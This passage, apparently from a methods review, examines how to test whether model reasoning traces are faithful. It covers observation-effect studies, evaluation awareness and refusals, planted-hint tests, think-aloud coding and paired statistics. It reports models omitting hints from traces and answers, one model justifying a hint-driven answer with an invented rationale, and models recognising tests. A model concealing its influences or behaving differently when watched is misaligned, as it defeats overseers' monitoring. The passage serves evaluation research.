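The averages fall in the order one might expect if observation encouraged a more varied vocabulary, and the five conditions differed overall (*p* = .031). But after correction for multiple comparisons, only the first and last rows of the table differed reliably from each other (*p* = .034). The most direct test of observation is between the first and fourth rows, and their 4.3-point difference was not significant. The study also provides little support for its claim that human observers have more effect than an AI auditor, because the AI condition did not differ reliably from any other.

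The type-token ratio also depends on length, because longer texts reuse more words such as "the" and so usually have lower ratios. The sessions with an audience had the longest messages and the smallest rise in the ratio, which is consistent with a length effect. However, their messages were only about 3 per cent longer on average, probably too little to explain the whole difference. Changes in length within a session could matter more. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo quote one message of 1,347 characters from round 3 of an observed session and another of only 431 from round 7 of an unobserved one. If messages got shorter over a session, the ratio would rise without any change in vocabulary. Calculating the ratio from the same number of words each time would remove this problem.

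They report two independent runs of four of the conditions as evidence that the result replicates, but the averages match surprisingly closely. In both runs, the average rise was 17.4 per cent for the audience condition, 24.8 for observation by researchers and 20.4 for no observation. For the observers without a named university, it was 24.5 in one run and 24.0 in the other. With 20 sessions per condition and so much variation between sessions, averages from two independent runs would typically differ by about two points. Three exact matches out of four would be very unlikely, so the agreement needs an explanation before it can count as evidence of replication.

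The debate topic may also have affected the results. The models were discussing the nature of AI, and in the statements about researchers and the AI auditor they read that the observer was evaluating their "ethical alignment" and how they represented their own nature. A model could respond to those criteria without responding to being observed. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo recognise that the topic could be a confound and recommend repeating the study with neutral topics.

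The effect, if real, is on style. The study did not measure task performance, and a debate about consciousness has no agreed answers to score against. The prompts did not tell the models that anyone would read their private reasoning, and the study did not compare the models with reasoning on and off. It is weak evidence that GPT-5.2's writing can change in response to a statement about observers, and it does not show whether monitoring a model's reasoning changes what the model does.

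### A monitoring notice on ordinary questions

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) comes closer to the evaluator's question. Mehta gave 11 models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics, history and law, each with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. In the baseline condition, he asked the models to think step by step. In the monitoring condition, he also told them that their reasoning was "being monitored and logged for research purposes" and asked them to report it accurately.

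Models mentioned the hint in 20.7 per cent of baseline trials and 21.8 per cent of monitored ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = .38). With about 1,900 trials in each condition, the study would probably have detected an average change of more than about four percentage points. In another, smaller experiment, stronger wordings raised the rate by at most 6.3 percentage points.

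The average may hide differences between models. Claude Opus 4 mentioned the hint in 7.0 per cent of baseline trials and 15.0 per cent of monitored ones, while Kimi K2 Thinking's rate fell from 29.2 to 25.0 per cent. With roughly 200 trials per condition, a rise as large as Claude's would be unusual by chance if only one model had been tested. But it is the most striking result among 11 models, and chance is more likely to produce one such rise among that many, so the result is a reason to test Claude Opus 4 again.

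The notice also both mentioned monitoring and asked for accuracy, so if models had mentioned the hint more often, either part could have been responsible. A null result is harder to explain this way, since the effects of the two parts would have had to cancel out. But Mehta detected mentions by searching for words and phrases, including common ones such as "notice" and "note that". The search could have counted some responses that said nothing about the hint, making a real difference harder to see.

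Mehta's experiment gives some evidence that a notice does not make models much more open about hints on average. Every model was told to reason in both conditions, so the experiment can't show whether a notice has a different effect on a model that reasons first than on one that answers at once. The experiment also didn't tell any model that its reasoning would go unread.

### When a model remarks that it is being tested

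Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being evaluated. Models sometimes write in their traces that a task looks like a test. Models that make such remarks also tend to refuse harmful requests more often, but this correlation does not by itself show that evaluation awareness causes the refusals.

An association between a model remarking that it is being tested and refusing a request doesn't alone show that one causes the other. A crude request for dangerous instructions may both look like a test and be easy to recognise as harmful, so the model could remark on the test and refuse for separate reasons.

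To test whether evaluation awareness causes refusals, researchers have used steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity while it works. Strengthening a pattern linked to evaluation awareness often increases refusals, but the same pattern may also affect refusal directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility using individual neurons, the small units whose combined activity produces a model's output.

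The researchers first found neurons whose activity differed between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same traces. They then fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average activity in the other sentences. Across several models and sets of harmful requests, the share of traces that mentioned testing fell from between 12.6 and 51.8 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

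In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, steering neurons to suppress remarks about testing also reduced refusals, even in runs that contained no such remark. Feng and colleagues estimate that the text of the remarks accounted for only 4 to 10 per cent of the reduction. Some of the neurons contributed directly to refusal. When the researchers preserved that contribution while still suppressing the remarks, about half of the lost refusals returned. A change in refusals after steering therefore doesn't show that a change in the model's belief about being tested caused it.

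The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the model's belief that it is being tested. The intervention also weakened an internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, even when the written text stayed the same. A model might recognize a test without saying so, and that recognition might still affect its answer. The result shows that a remark in the trace is poor evidence of what caused the model's behavior. The experiment covered only one model's refusals, so the proportions may differ for other models or behaviors.

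Recognising a test is also different from expecting a reader. A model could take a task for an automatically scored exam and expect no one to read its reasoning, or it could expect a supervisor to read its reasoning during real work. A prompt that mentions a reader might affect either belief. A tester who assigns such prompts at random can measure the effect of mentioning a reader, but should not describe this as the effect of believing there is one. Developers can also change a model's reasoning by scoring its content during training, even if the model has no belief about a reader, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns.

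### A two-by-two test

To separate the effect of being observed from the effect of reasoning, a tester needs to run the model with reasoning on and with reasoning off, and under each setting tell it in some conversations that its text will be read and in others that it will not. The model should do the same tasks in all four conditions, in fresh conversations, with the same answer format and the same method of switching reasoning off.

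The statement telling the model whether it is observed has to make sense whether or not the model reasons. "A person will read your reasoning" would be confusing with reasoning off, and might prompt the model to write reasoning in its answer. A better pair is "A person will read any working and answers from this session" and "No person will read any working and answers from this session." The word "any" covers a session with no working, and the two sentences differ by only one word. Neither includes a request for accuracy or a mention of evaluation, which would add further differences between the conditions.

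The second sentence can be true even if a program scores the answers, as long as nobody looks at the text. "Nothing will read your answers" would then be false. However, the model might still expect a program to read its working, so this pair tests the effect of a human reader, not of monitoring in general.

The accuracies below are invented to show the calculation.

| Statement | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain from reasoning |
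|---|---|---|---|
| No person will read | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
| A person will read | 71% | 84% | 13 points |
| Gain from saying a person will read | 1 point | 6 points | |

The interaction is the difference between the two gains from reasoning:

(84 − 71) − (78 − 70) = 13 − 8 = 5 points

Comparing the two statements gives the same answer, since 6 − 1 is also 5. Reasoning helped in both rows, but by 5 points more when the prompt said a person would read the text. If the statement had added 6 points whether or not the model reasoned, the accuracies in the second row would have been 76 and 84 per cent and the interaction zero.

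A tester who ran only the first and last combinations would see accuracy rise from 70 to 84 per cent and might attribute all 14 points to reasoning. The full design shows that reasoning alone adds 8 points, the statement alone adds 1, and the other 5 appear only when both are present.

This pattern would suggest that the statement mainly affects what the model does while reasoning. The model might, for example, check its work more often, which the tester could look for in the traces. A model that must answer immediately has less chance to respond to the statement, so a small effect with reasoning off would not be surprising.

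An interaction can also depend on the scale used to measure it. If a model already gets 97 per cent of questions right, no statement can add 6 points, so it helps to look at the share of errors removed as well. In the invented example, reasoning removes 8 of the 30 errors per hundred questions (27 per cent) when no person will read the text, and 13 of 29 (45 per cent) when a person will. The interaction therefore appears on both scales.

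The four combinations still can't show which statement changed the model's behavior, because telling a model that nobody will read its work also brings up the subject of reading. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) makes a similar point about people, who may doubt a promise that nobody is watching or suspect that it is part of a test. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo included a statement about observation in every condition, so they couldn't tell whether their unobserved models were behaving as they normally would.

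The tester can deal with this by adding a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "Questions in this session cover several subjects and vary in length." Testing all three statements with reasoning off and on makes six combinations. If the model scores 78 per cent with the neutral sentence and reasoning on, the promise of a reader raised accuracy by 6 points and the denial had no effect. If it scores 84 per cent, the promise had no effect and the denial lowered accuracy by 6 points. The original interaction would be 5 points in both cases. If the model scores 90 per cent, both statements lowered accuracy, perhaps because both mention a reader.

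Each statement should have several wordings, because a model may react to a particular word. If the effect appears with "a person will read" but not with "someone will look at", the model is probably reacting to the wording. The same calculation works for outcomes other than accuracy, such as the share of runs in which an agent breaks a rule, which may matter more to an evaluator.

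## Checking whether the reported reasoning is accurate and complete

A verbal report can be inaccurate even when giving it doesn't change behaviour. Suppose a student sees the anagram GORRI and the word "rigor" comes to mind at once. Asked to think aloud, the student may still talk about trying different first letters, because that is how people usually solve anagrams. The answer is right and comes at about the usual time, so a comparison with a silent control would not reveal that the report is inaccurate. Russo and colleagues point out that most of a protocol could be inaccurate without affecting accuracy on the task, because people are unlikely to misreport the solution itself. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues' model wrote out the steps of a multiplication by 1,000 but copied the product from the question.

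Because nobody has a perfect record of a person's thinking, psychologists compare the protocol with several things they can observe or work out, each of which can expose different mistakes.

### Coding a protocol

Researchers often begin with a task analysis, which lists the information that each plausible method would need. Here are the steps for two ways of multiplying 17 by 45.

| School method | Shortcut |
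|---|---|
| 7 × 5 = 35, carry the 3 | 20 × 45 = 900 |
| 7 × 45 = 315 | 3 × 45 = 135 |
| 10 × 45 = 450 | 900 − 135 = 765 |
| 315 + 450 = 765 | |

The researcher then divides the transcript into short segments and gives each one a code from the list. This invented protocol has six.

| Segment | Code |
|---|---|
| "seven fives, thirty-five" | School method, first step |
| "carry three" | School method, first step |
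| "three fifteen" | School method, second step |
| "um, okay" | No content |
| "four fifty" | School method, third step |
| "seven sixty-five" | Answer, fits both methods |

Four segments fit only the school method and none fits only the shortcut, so the protocol supports the school method. If the person had said just "nine hundred" and "seven sixty-five", the shortcut would be the better guess. In that case, the coder should record the 135 as an inference, because the person never said it.

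The accuracy of a task analysis depends on the theory behind it. Russo and colleagues warn that the researcher has to know which steps a person would attend to and which would be automatic, but the protocols are often meant to test the theory that supplies this knowledge. They also suggest comparing a person's protocols from repeated trials to look for omissions and inventions, but they find neither approach very satisfactory.

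A second person should code at least some of the material without seeing the first person's codes. Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, especially if most segments belong in one category. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of segments on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they label each of 20 segments as either calculation or other talk and agree on 17, so *p*ₒ is 0.85. If one coder labels 14 segments as calculation and the other labels 13, *p*ₑ is (0.70 × 0.65) + (0.30 × 0.35) = 0.56. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.66. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

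In their 1989 experiment, Russo and colleagues had one judge code 448 protocols and a second judge check a tenth of them. Reliability ranged from .76 for gambles to .93 for addition. These figures measure how similarly the two judges understood the words, not whether the reports were accurate, since both judges could agree perfectly about a report that the speaker had made up.

### Predicting what the person does

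If a protocol identifies the right method, it should also predict behaviour the coder has not yet seen. Someone who uses the school method and forgets to carry the 3 will get 285 instead of 315, and a final answer of 735. Someone who uses the shortcut and forgets the carry in 3 × 45 will get 125 instead of 135, and a final answer of 775. A researcher can use protocols from some problems to predict the mistakes on others.

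Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment by Wilson that used people's own rules to check whether their reports were complete. While learning a concept, the participants wrote down their rule for recognising examples and then sorted a test series. A week later they sorted the series again, using only what they had written. Newcomers also sorted it from the same descriptions. The participants' second attempts agreed more closely with the newcomers' sorting than with their own first attempts. The participants had evidently known something during the experiment that they had not written down.

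But all the attempts agreed fairly well, so the written rules captured much of what people were doing. The rules averaged only about eight words, and longer descriptions might have captured more. The test items may also have reminded people of earlier examples that they could not recall while writing their rules.

A researcher can also mistake a correct report for a wrong one. In learning experiments, people often describe a rule that differs from the experimenter's but usually gives the same answers. If that is the rule they were using, their report is accurate. The researcher should therefore test whether the stated rule predicts the person's choices, including the wrong ones. In a study by Frankel, Levine and Karpf, people's descriptions of how they had been choosing accounted for more than 90 per cent of their responses.

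Researchers can also check the timing of a report against behaviour. DeNike had people write down their thoughts throughout a learning experiment, and their behaviour changed on the trial when they first wrote a correct hypothesis. In Ericsson's work on the sliding-tile puzzle, people criticised their earlier moves each time they reversed a pair of them. If someone had praised a move while undoing it, the researcher would have had reason to doubt the protocol.

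Eye movements can confirm that a person looked at what they describe. Hertzum summarises a study by Guan and others in which people used a computer and then reported what they had been thinking. Of the screen elements they mentioned, 88 per cent matched the record of where they had looked. Another 9 per cent were misstatements, which inserted extra elements between the ones they had looked at, and 3 per cent were fabrications. These percentages cover only what people mentioned, not what they looked at and left out. They also can't show whether people were thinking about an element while looking at it.

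Response times are a cruder check. In Ericsson and Simon's theory, the smallest steps a person can report take a second or two each, so someone who answers 17 × 45 in two seconds probably didn't go through every step of the school method, even if they report doing so. People also get much faster when they repeat similar tasks, and may start recognising a pattern instead of working through the meaning. So a detailed account of a very fast answer late in an experiment may describe how the person solved the earlier problems.

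### Reporting during the task or afterwards

Russo and colleagues compared what students said while thinking aloud with what they reported after working silently. For the later reports, students had either their answer or the problem as a reminder. The table gives the average number of statements per protocol.

| Task | Thinking aloud | Afterwards, with the answer | Afterwards, with the problem |
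|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 10.1 | 7.6 | 13.3 |
| Anagrams | 13.2 | About 5 | 6.3 |
| Gambles | 9.7 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| Raven's matrices | 17.7 | 4.6 | 10.3 |

People can reconstruct little of their process from an answer alone, so the researchers used the fall in the answer-only condition to measure forgetting. The fall was largest for Raven's matrices, at 74 per cent. On addition problems, students lost about 82 per cent of the early inferences but only 30 per cent of the final ones, probably because partial sums are easy to confuse with one another.

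With the problem in view, students could work through it again and report the second attempt as if it were the first. This is easiest when the task has a standard procedure, as addition and gambles do. On those tasks, the reports were about as long as concurrent ones or longer. The text of the 1989 paper lists addition among the tasks where the number of statements fell, but its table shows a 32 per cent rise, from 10.1 to 13.3. The rise makes it more plausible that students reworked the problems than a fall would have.

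The comparison doesn't prove that the additional statements were false. Adding in one's head puts a heavy load on memory, and students who were thinking aloud may have skipped steps that other students could later report. Russo and colleagues used the concurrent protocols as a benchmark without assuming that they were complete. The samples were also tiny. Twelve students received each kind of reminder, each on only one of the four tasks, so there were three students per task for each kind. The statistical test compared protocols by reporting method alone, so it did not account for students who produced more than one.

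The usability studies in Hertzum's meta-analysis contain 42 comparisons of concurrent and retrospective reports. Task success was similar with both. Across 16 comparisons with 520 users, the success rate with retrospective reports was 1.04 times the rate with concurrent ones (95 per cent confidence interval 0.94 to 1.15). Most of the comparisons were too small to detect a modest difference on their own, but together they make a large one unlikely.

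The evidence about content is much weaker. The conclusion that people explain more afterwards rests on four comparisons with 90 users. The share of explanations and descriptions of problems was 1.27 standard deviations higher on average, but the interval ran from −1.31 to 3.85. Two comparisons found a large increase and the other two found almost none. The total amount people said varied just as widely. In one study they said five times as much during the task as afterwards, while in another they said four times as much afterwards as during the task.

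A short report can still be accurate. In a study by McDonald and others that Hertzum includes, users made an average of 156 statements while thinking aloud and only 31 afterwards. When the researchers compared the two sets, they found inaccuracies in just 2.4 per cent of the later statements. A researcher might rely on a later report that mentions noticing a particular button, but a report that omits the button is poor evidence that the person missed it.

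### Questions that supply the answer

When a report leaves out a subgoal X, the experimenter can ask "Did you use X as a subgoal?", but a yes is weaker evidence than an unprompted mention of X. Ericsson and Simon place a third probe between these two, in which the experimenter asks whether the person used any subgoals, and the person names X. Naming X takes some knowledge of the problem, but the person can tell from the question what the experimenter hopes to hear, and may be able to work out a suitable subgoal on the spot. An unprompted mention at the right point in the account is harder to explain unless the person remembers having had the goal.

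Ericsson and Simon note that no researcher would let people show they had solved a problem by raising a hand. The researcher asks for the solution, because it is hard to give one without having found it. A good question about reasoning likewise asks for something the person could not easily produce by guessing.

Offering a fixed list of replies is worse still, because people may choose an option even if none fits how they were thinking, and the researcher cannot detect this from the choice. General questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" are also risky after a long experiment, because people may describe how the tasks ought to be done, or redo one in their head and generalise from that. Researchers who interviewed wartime pilots avoided this by asking each pilot to think of a particular flight when he had felt severe vertigo, and then to describe what he had seen, heard or felt.

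The same applies to asking a model whether a professor's opinion influenced its answer. The suspected cause is in the question and the opinion is still in the prompt, so the model can give a plausible yes or no whether or not it used the opinion. A mention of the professor in the reasoning trace before anyone asks is better evidence.

### Automated coding

Coding recordings by hand is so slow that classic think-aloud studies often had only a few participants. For their recordings of people playing the Game of 24, Wurgaft and colleagues used one program to transcribe the speech and a language model to turn each transcript into a graph of the person's search. Each point in the graph is the set of numbers still available, and each line is an operation. For example, someone who starts with 1, 2, 3 and 4 and says "two times three is six" moves to a point with 1, 4 and 6. Another program checked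 the graphs for errors such as wrong arithmetic and sent faulty ones back to the model, up to five times.

Two of the researchers coded 50 randomly chosen trials by hand for comparison. All seven language models tested agreed less with the two humans than the humans agreed with each other. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose graphs usually looked sensible even where they differed from the humans' graphs. It coded all 4,947 usable trials, from 541 people, in under two hours for $74. At their pace, the human coders would have needed about 816 hours.

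The graphs showed patterns that a small study could easily have missed. People tried addition most often, followed closely by multiplication and subtraction, and tried division far less. They mentioned a subgoal, such as making two numbers that multiply to 24, in only 9 per cent of trials. Different people also tended to follow the same short sequences of operations, much more than a program that made random legal moves did.

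The comparison with human coders was demanding in one respect, because both humans belonged to the team that had written the model's ten worked examples and so probably shared habits that other coders would not. But the graphs are based on the assumption that people solve these puzzles by searching through arithmetic operations. If someone recognised a solution at once and then described some steps, the program would draw those steps as a search.

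A language model may also fill gaps that a speaker left. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) give some reason to worry about this in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, although they studied imitation rather than coding. They used 630 remarks by ten students working on chemistry problems and had GPT-4.1 continue them as a novice might. The model's remarks were longer than the students' own and followed more smoothly from what came before. After a student had said only "Two atoms", the model set out a solution to the whole problem. An automated coder with the same tendency could make a search look more orderly than the person reported, so researchers should compare some graphs with the recordings.

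### Planting a hint

With models, a tester can plant a cause and see whether it appears in the trace, much as Maier did with people and his swinging cord. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in all. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option.

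Young counted a hint as influential if the model chose a different option without it and switched to the hinted option with it. For the five hints that added text to the prompt, this happened in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, or about 34 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the traces in 7,161 of those cases, or 69.7 per cent, as acknowledging the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

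Young also classified the same traces by searching for telltale phrases and passing the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. This raised the overall rate to 82.6 per cent and changed how the hints ranked.

| What the hint told the model | Influenced cases | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
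| A Stanford professor believes this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint went from second lowest to highest. The phrase search accepted any matching mention of a professor, whereas Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The two methods might therefore score a trace differently if it mentions the professor's view but gives other grounds for choosing the same option. Young cites a separate analysis of these cases in which kappa between classifiers fell as low as 0.06 for this hint, barely better than chance. Nobody labelled a sample by hand to check which method was right. The rates are therefore useful as evidence that traces often omit an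 influence, but not for ranking models or hints precisely.

The count of influenced cases is uncertain too. Each model answered only once per condition, and a model that is nearly equally likely to choose either of two options may switch for reasons unrelated to the hint's content. Some traces may therefore have left out the hint because it had no effect. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt would show how often answers switch for unrelated reasons.

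Repeated runs would also help, and would answer Smith and Miller's objection to judging individual reports by group effects. A tester can give the same model the same question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. If the model chooses the hinted option 70 times with the hint and 10 times without, about 60 of the 70 choices are probably due to the hint. The tester would then expect accurate traces to attribute the choice to the hint in roughly 60 of those 70 cases.

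Results also depend on how the tester words the hint and whether it helps the model. Chen and others earlier reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39 per cent of the time. Young's study found a rate of 74.8 per cent, but used more explicit hints and a different judge. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. All of Young's hints were misleading, and a test that uses only such hints might overstate how often the trace acknowledges helpful ones.

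### Influence missing from the answer

A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and the visible answers separately for words related to the hint. It covers almost the same cases, plus 186 in which the hinted option had moved to the top of the list.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
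| Trace does not | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The percentages are shares of all 10,506 cases. The answer left out the hint in 63 per cent of the 9,222 cases in which the trace mentioned it. In roughly one case in eight, neither the trace nor the answer contained any of the words.

Many of these answers were a single letter, so they couldn't acknowledge a hint. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in its answers, although 93 per cent of its traces did. Part of the gap arises because models explain less in their answers, and the prompt did nothing to discourage this, since it asked them to select one option. The word search also counted words such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which can occur in ordinary reasoning, and it would have missed a paraphrase.

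Some answers are more troubling than those that give only a letter. On a question about diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. The hint pointed to option D, and the model chose D in its answer, justifying it with an explanation about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the trace. Someone who read only the answer would see a medical argument and have no reason to suspect a hint. The trace is the better record here, though it may also be incomplete.

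### Editing the reasoning and rerunning it

An experimenter can change a step in a model's written reasoning and let the model continue, which can't be done with a person's thoughts. Lanham and others at Anthropic shortened and paraphrased the reasoning traces of Claude models and inserted mistakes into them. They found that the answers depended on the reasoning considerably more in some tasks than in others. When an inserted mistake carries through to the answer, as the altered carry did in Zhu and colleagues' multiplication experiment, the model must have used that part of the text. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the mistake. The tester can often tell which by reading what the model writes next.

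The truncated-trace method can also show that a model would have given its final answer long before it finished reasoning, though the later steps might still actually check that answer.

Du and colleagues left the text unaltered and restarted the model 50 times at each point to measure how much each step changed its chance of reaching its original answer. With 50 restarts, an estimate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has one of about 10, so a single difference of 10 points could easily be noise. The researchers therefore looked for lasting shifts across many steps, and called a step consequential only when they were at least 95 per cent confident that its effect exceeded a set threshold.

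They did this for ten responses to each of 180 mathematics questions, then tested whether other models, acting as judges, could identify the consequential steps by reading the responses. Only about 2 per cent of steps were consequential in responses from Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off. The best judge without special training did better than guessing, but scored only a ninth to a sixth of the maximum that measurement noise would allow. Training judges for the task helped, especially with responses that ended in a wrong answer. For correct responses to questions like those in training, the trained judges still reached only about 10 to 20 per cent of that maximum.

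Human judges might do better, and the models that wrote the traces were small. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model's answer depended on the step a reader marks as "key" in its trace. It is weaker evidence about whether the steps are true, because a step can be necessary and accurately reported yet have no measurable importance. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that can evaluate a logical expression correctly from any starting point. The model may need to work out each part, but no single step changes its chance of success, because it would have worked out that part anyway.

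They also used this measure to test the effect of a hint. Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode on, read 100 stories and judged whether each author had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58 per cent of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested an answer, the model agreed with it 95 per cent of the time, and only 15 per cent of its responses contained such a step. The hint apparently determined most answers before the model wrote anything. A trace that mentioned the hint would pass Young's test even if the reasoning after that mention had no effect on the answer.

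Testers can also look inside the model for evidence that doesn't depend on what it writes. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes work by Boppana and others, who trained simple programs to read a model's likely answer from its internal activity. They found that models often settled on an answer early and kept writing reasoning. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used a look-up process in addition that its explanation left out. Such evidence is closer to an independent record of the process than the eye movements psychologists can measure. But the model may not yet be using an answer that a program can read from its activity, so testers still have to alter the activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

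Even with these tools, a hint test covers only the influence that the tester planted. Suppose a trace mentions the professor's opinion and then gives three reasons from physics. The test counts the hint as acknowledged but does not check whether the physics influenced the answer. The test also would not reveal a preference for the first option on the list. In the 186 cases where that option's new position seems to have changed the answer, Young's main analysis could not score the traces because the prompt contained no hint text to acknowledge.

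## Deciding whether a measured difference is real and large enough to matter

Suppose a tester gives a model the same 400 questions with its reasoning off and then on. It gets 280 right without reasoning (70 per cent) and 288 right with it (72 per cent). Small differences like this are common. A standard significance test gives *p* = .45, so the tester has no good evidence that reasoning made a difference. As in the small studies of thinking aloud, this result doesn't show that reasoning had no effect.

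### Two points, give or take five

The two totals don't show how many answers changed. In this example, adding reasoning changed 60 answers from wrong to right and 52 from right to wrong.

| | Right with reasoning | Wrong with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right without reasoning | 228 | 52 |
| Wrong without reasoning | 60 | 60 |

To compare the conditions item by item, the tester scores each question as +1 if the answer became right, −1 if it became wrong and 0 if its correctness did not change. The average of these scores is the difference in accuracy:

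*d* = (60 − 52) / 400 = 0.02, or 2 points

The standard error measures how much *d* would typically vary if the tester repeated the experiment with new questions of the same kind. It depends on the flip rate *p*, the share of questions whose correctness changed, which is 112/400 or 0.28:

SE = √((*p* − *d*²) / *n*) = √((0.28 − 0.0004) / 400) = 0.026, or about 2.6 points

The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from about −3.2 to 7.2 points. It includes zero, so the test does not establish an effect, but it also includes a loss of 3 points and a gain of 7.

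The tester could have worked this out beforehand from the likely flip rate. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports the smallest change that each comparison would detect 80 per cent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. Here, 2.8 standard errors is about 7.4 points.

Scoring each question in both conditions makes the estimate more precise, because a question that is hard in one condition is usually hard in the other. If the tester had used different questions in each condition, the standard error would have been 3.2 points, and the tester would have needed nearly 50% more questions to match the precision of the paired test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation whenever two sets of results come from the same questions.

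### Testing for equivalence

To show that reasoning makes no important difference, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first chooses an equivalence margin *m*, the largest difference that they will treat as negligible. The usual procedure, which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) sets out, consists of two one-sided tests. One checks whether the difference is reliably above −*m*, and the other whether it is reliably below +*m*. With a margin of 3 points and the unrounded standard error of 2.64, the results are:

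(2 + 3) / 2.64 = 1.89

(2 − 3) / 2.64 = −0.38

The first number has to be above 1.645 and the second below −1.645. The first test passes, so reasoning probably did not lower the model's score by 3 points or more. The second fails, so a gain of 3 points or more is still possible. The example therefore shows neither an effect nor equivalence.

The same check can be done by seeing whether a 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The level is 90 rather than 95 per cent because each test has its own 5 per cent error rate. Here the interval runs from −2.3 to 6.3. Even if the two scores had been identical, it would have extended about 4.4 points on either side of zero, so with 400 questions and this flip rate, no result close to zero could have shown equivalence within 3 points.

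The tester must fix the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise they could choose 6.4 points, which is just wide enough for the example to pass. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, one altered to use fewer computing resources, was as good as the original, and found that none had a numerical margin stated in advance. Kaplan acknowledges that he did not fix his reference margin of 5 points before the measurements.

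There is no standard margin, so the tester has to justify one. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the groups of models it compared were 30 to 48 points apart, and also reported results for 3 and 7. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also used 5 points, and reported the smallest margin at which each comparison would pass so that readers who disagree with 5 can apply their own.

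A difference can be both statistically reliable and negligible. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on puzzles in English and Korean. Four models showed reliable differences of up to 4.8 points, well within the paper's 10-point margin for negligible differences. That margin may suit puzzles whose difficulty is only roughly matched. In a safety test, a rise in rule-breaking from 5 to 14 per cent would count as negligible under the same margin.

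Kou and colleagues found that reasoning made most models read "some" and "or" more literally. They also tested for equivalence on pairs of words such as "good" and "excellent", where calling a meal good may suggest that it was not excellent. Using a margin of 3 points, they found equivalence in only 2 of 42 models. Reasoning did not necessarily change the other 40, as four of their results show.

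| Model | Change with more reasoning, in points (95% interval) | Conclusion for a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.3 (−2.5 to 1.9) | Equivalent |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 (−2.6 to 4.0) | Undecided |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.5 (2.4 to 8.8) | A real change, but perhaps smaller than 3 |
| MiMo-7B-SFT | −23.0 (−30.0 to −15.9) | A real change, larger than 3 |

On a separate set of 95 indirect answers, Qwen3-4B's accuracy changed by only −0.4 points, but the interval ran from −7.2 to 6.8. Kou and colleagues concluded that this set was too small to establish equivalence within 3 points.

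### Running the silent condition against itself

In the example, 28 per cent of the answers changed between right and wrong although the scores differed by only 2 points. Singh compared compressed models with their originals and found the same pattern. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two scores were identical, the models got different questions right.

Some of the 112 outcomes that changed between the two conditions would have changed even without reasoning. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a question that a model gets right half the time will flip between right and wrong in half of all pairs of runs, even if the test stays the same. The example lacks a control for this, so the tester should run the silent condition a second time and count the flips between the two silent runs.

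Kaplan asked each of 40 combinations of model and settings every question twice. On questions about whether a model would seek more resources than its task needed, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. He also found that the same model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Testers should therefore mix the runs from all conditions on the same server, so that a change of server isn't mistaken for an effect of reasoning.

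A second run with reasoning on is useful too, since reasoning may make answers more or less consistent. Suppose that 20 per cent of answers flip between the two silent runs and 16 per cent between the two reasoning runs. If *x*ᵢ is the model's chance of getting question *i* right without reasoning and *y*ᵢ its chance with reasoning, the expected flip rate between conditions is

average of the two rerun rates + average of (*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)²

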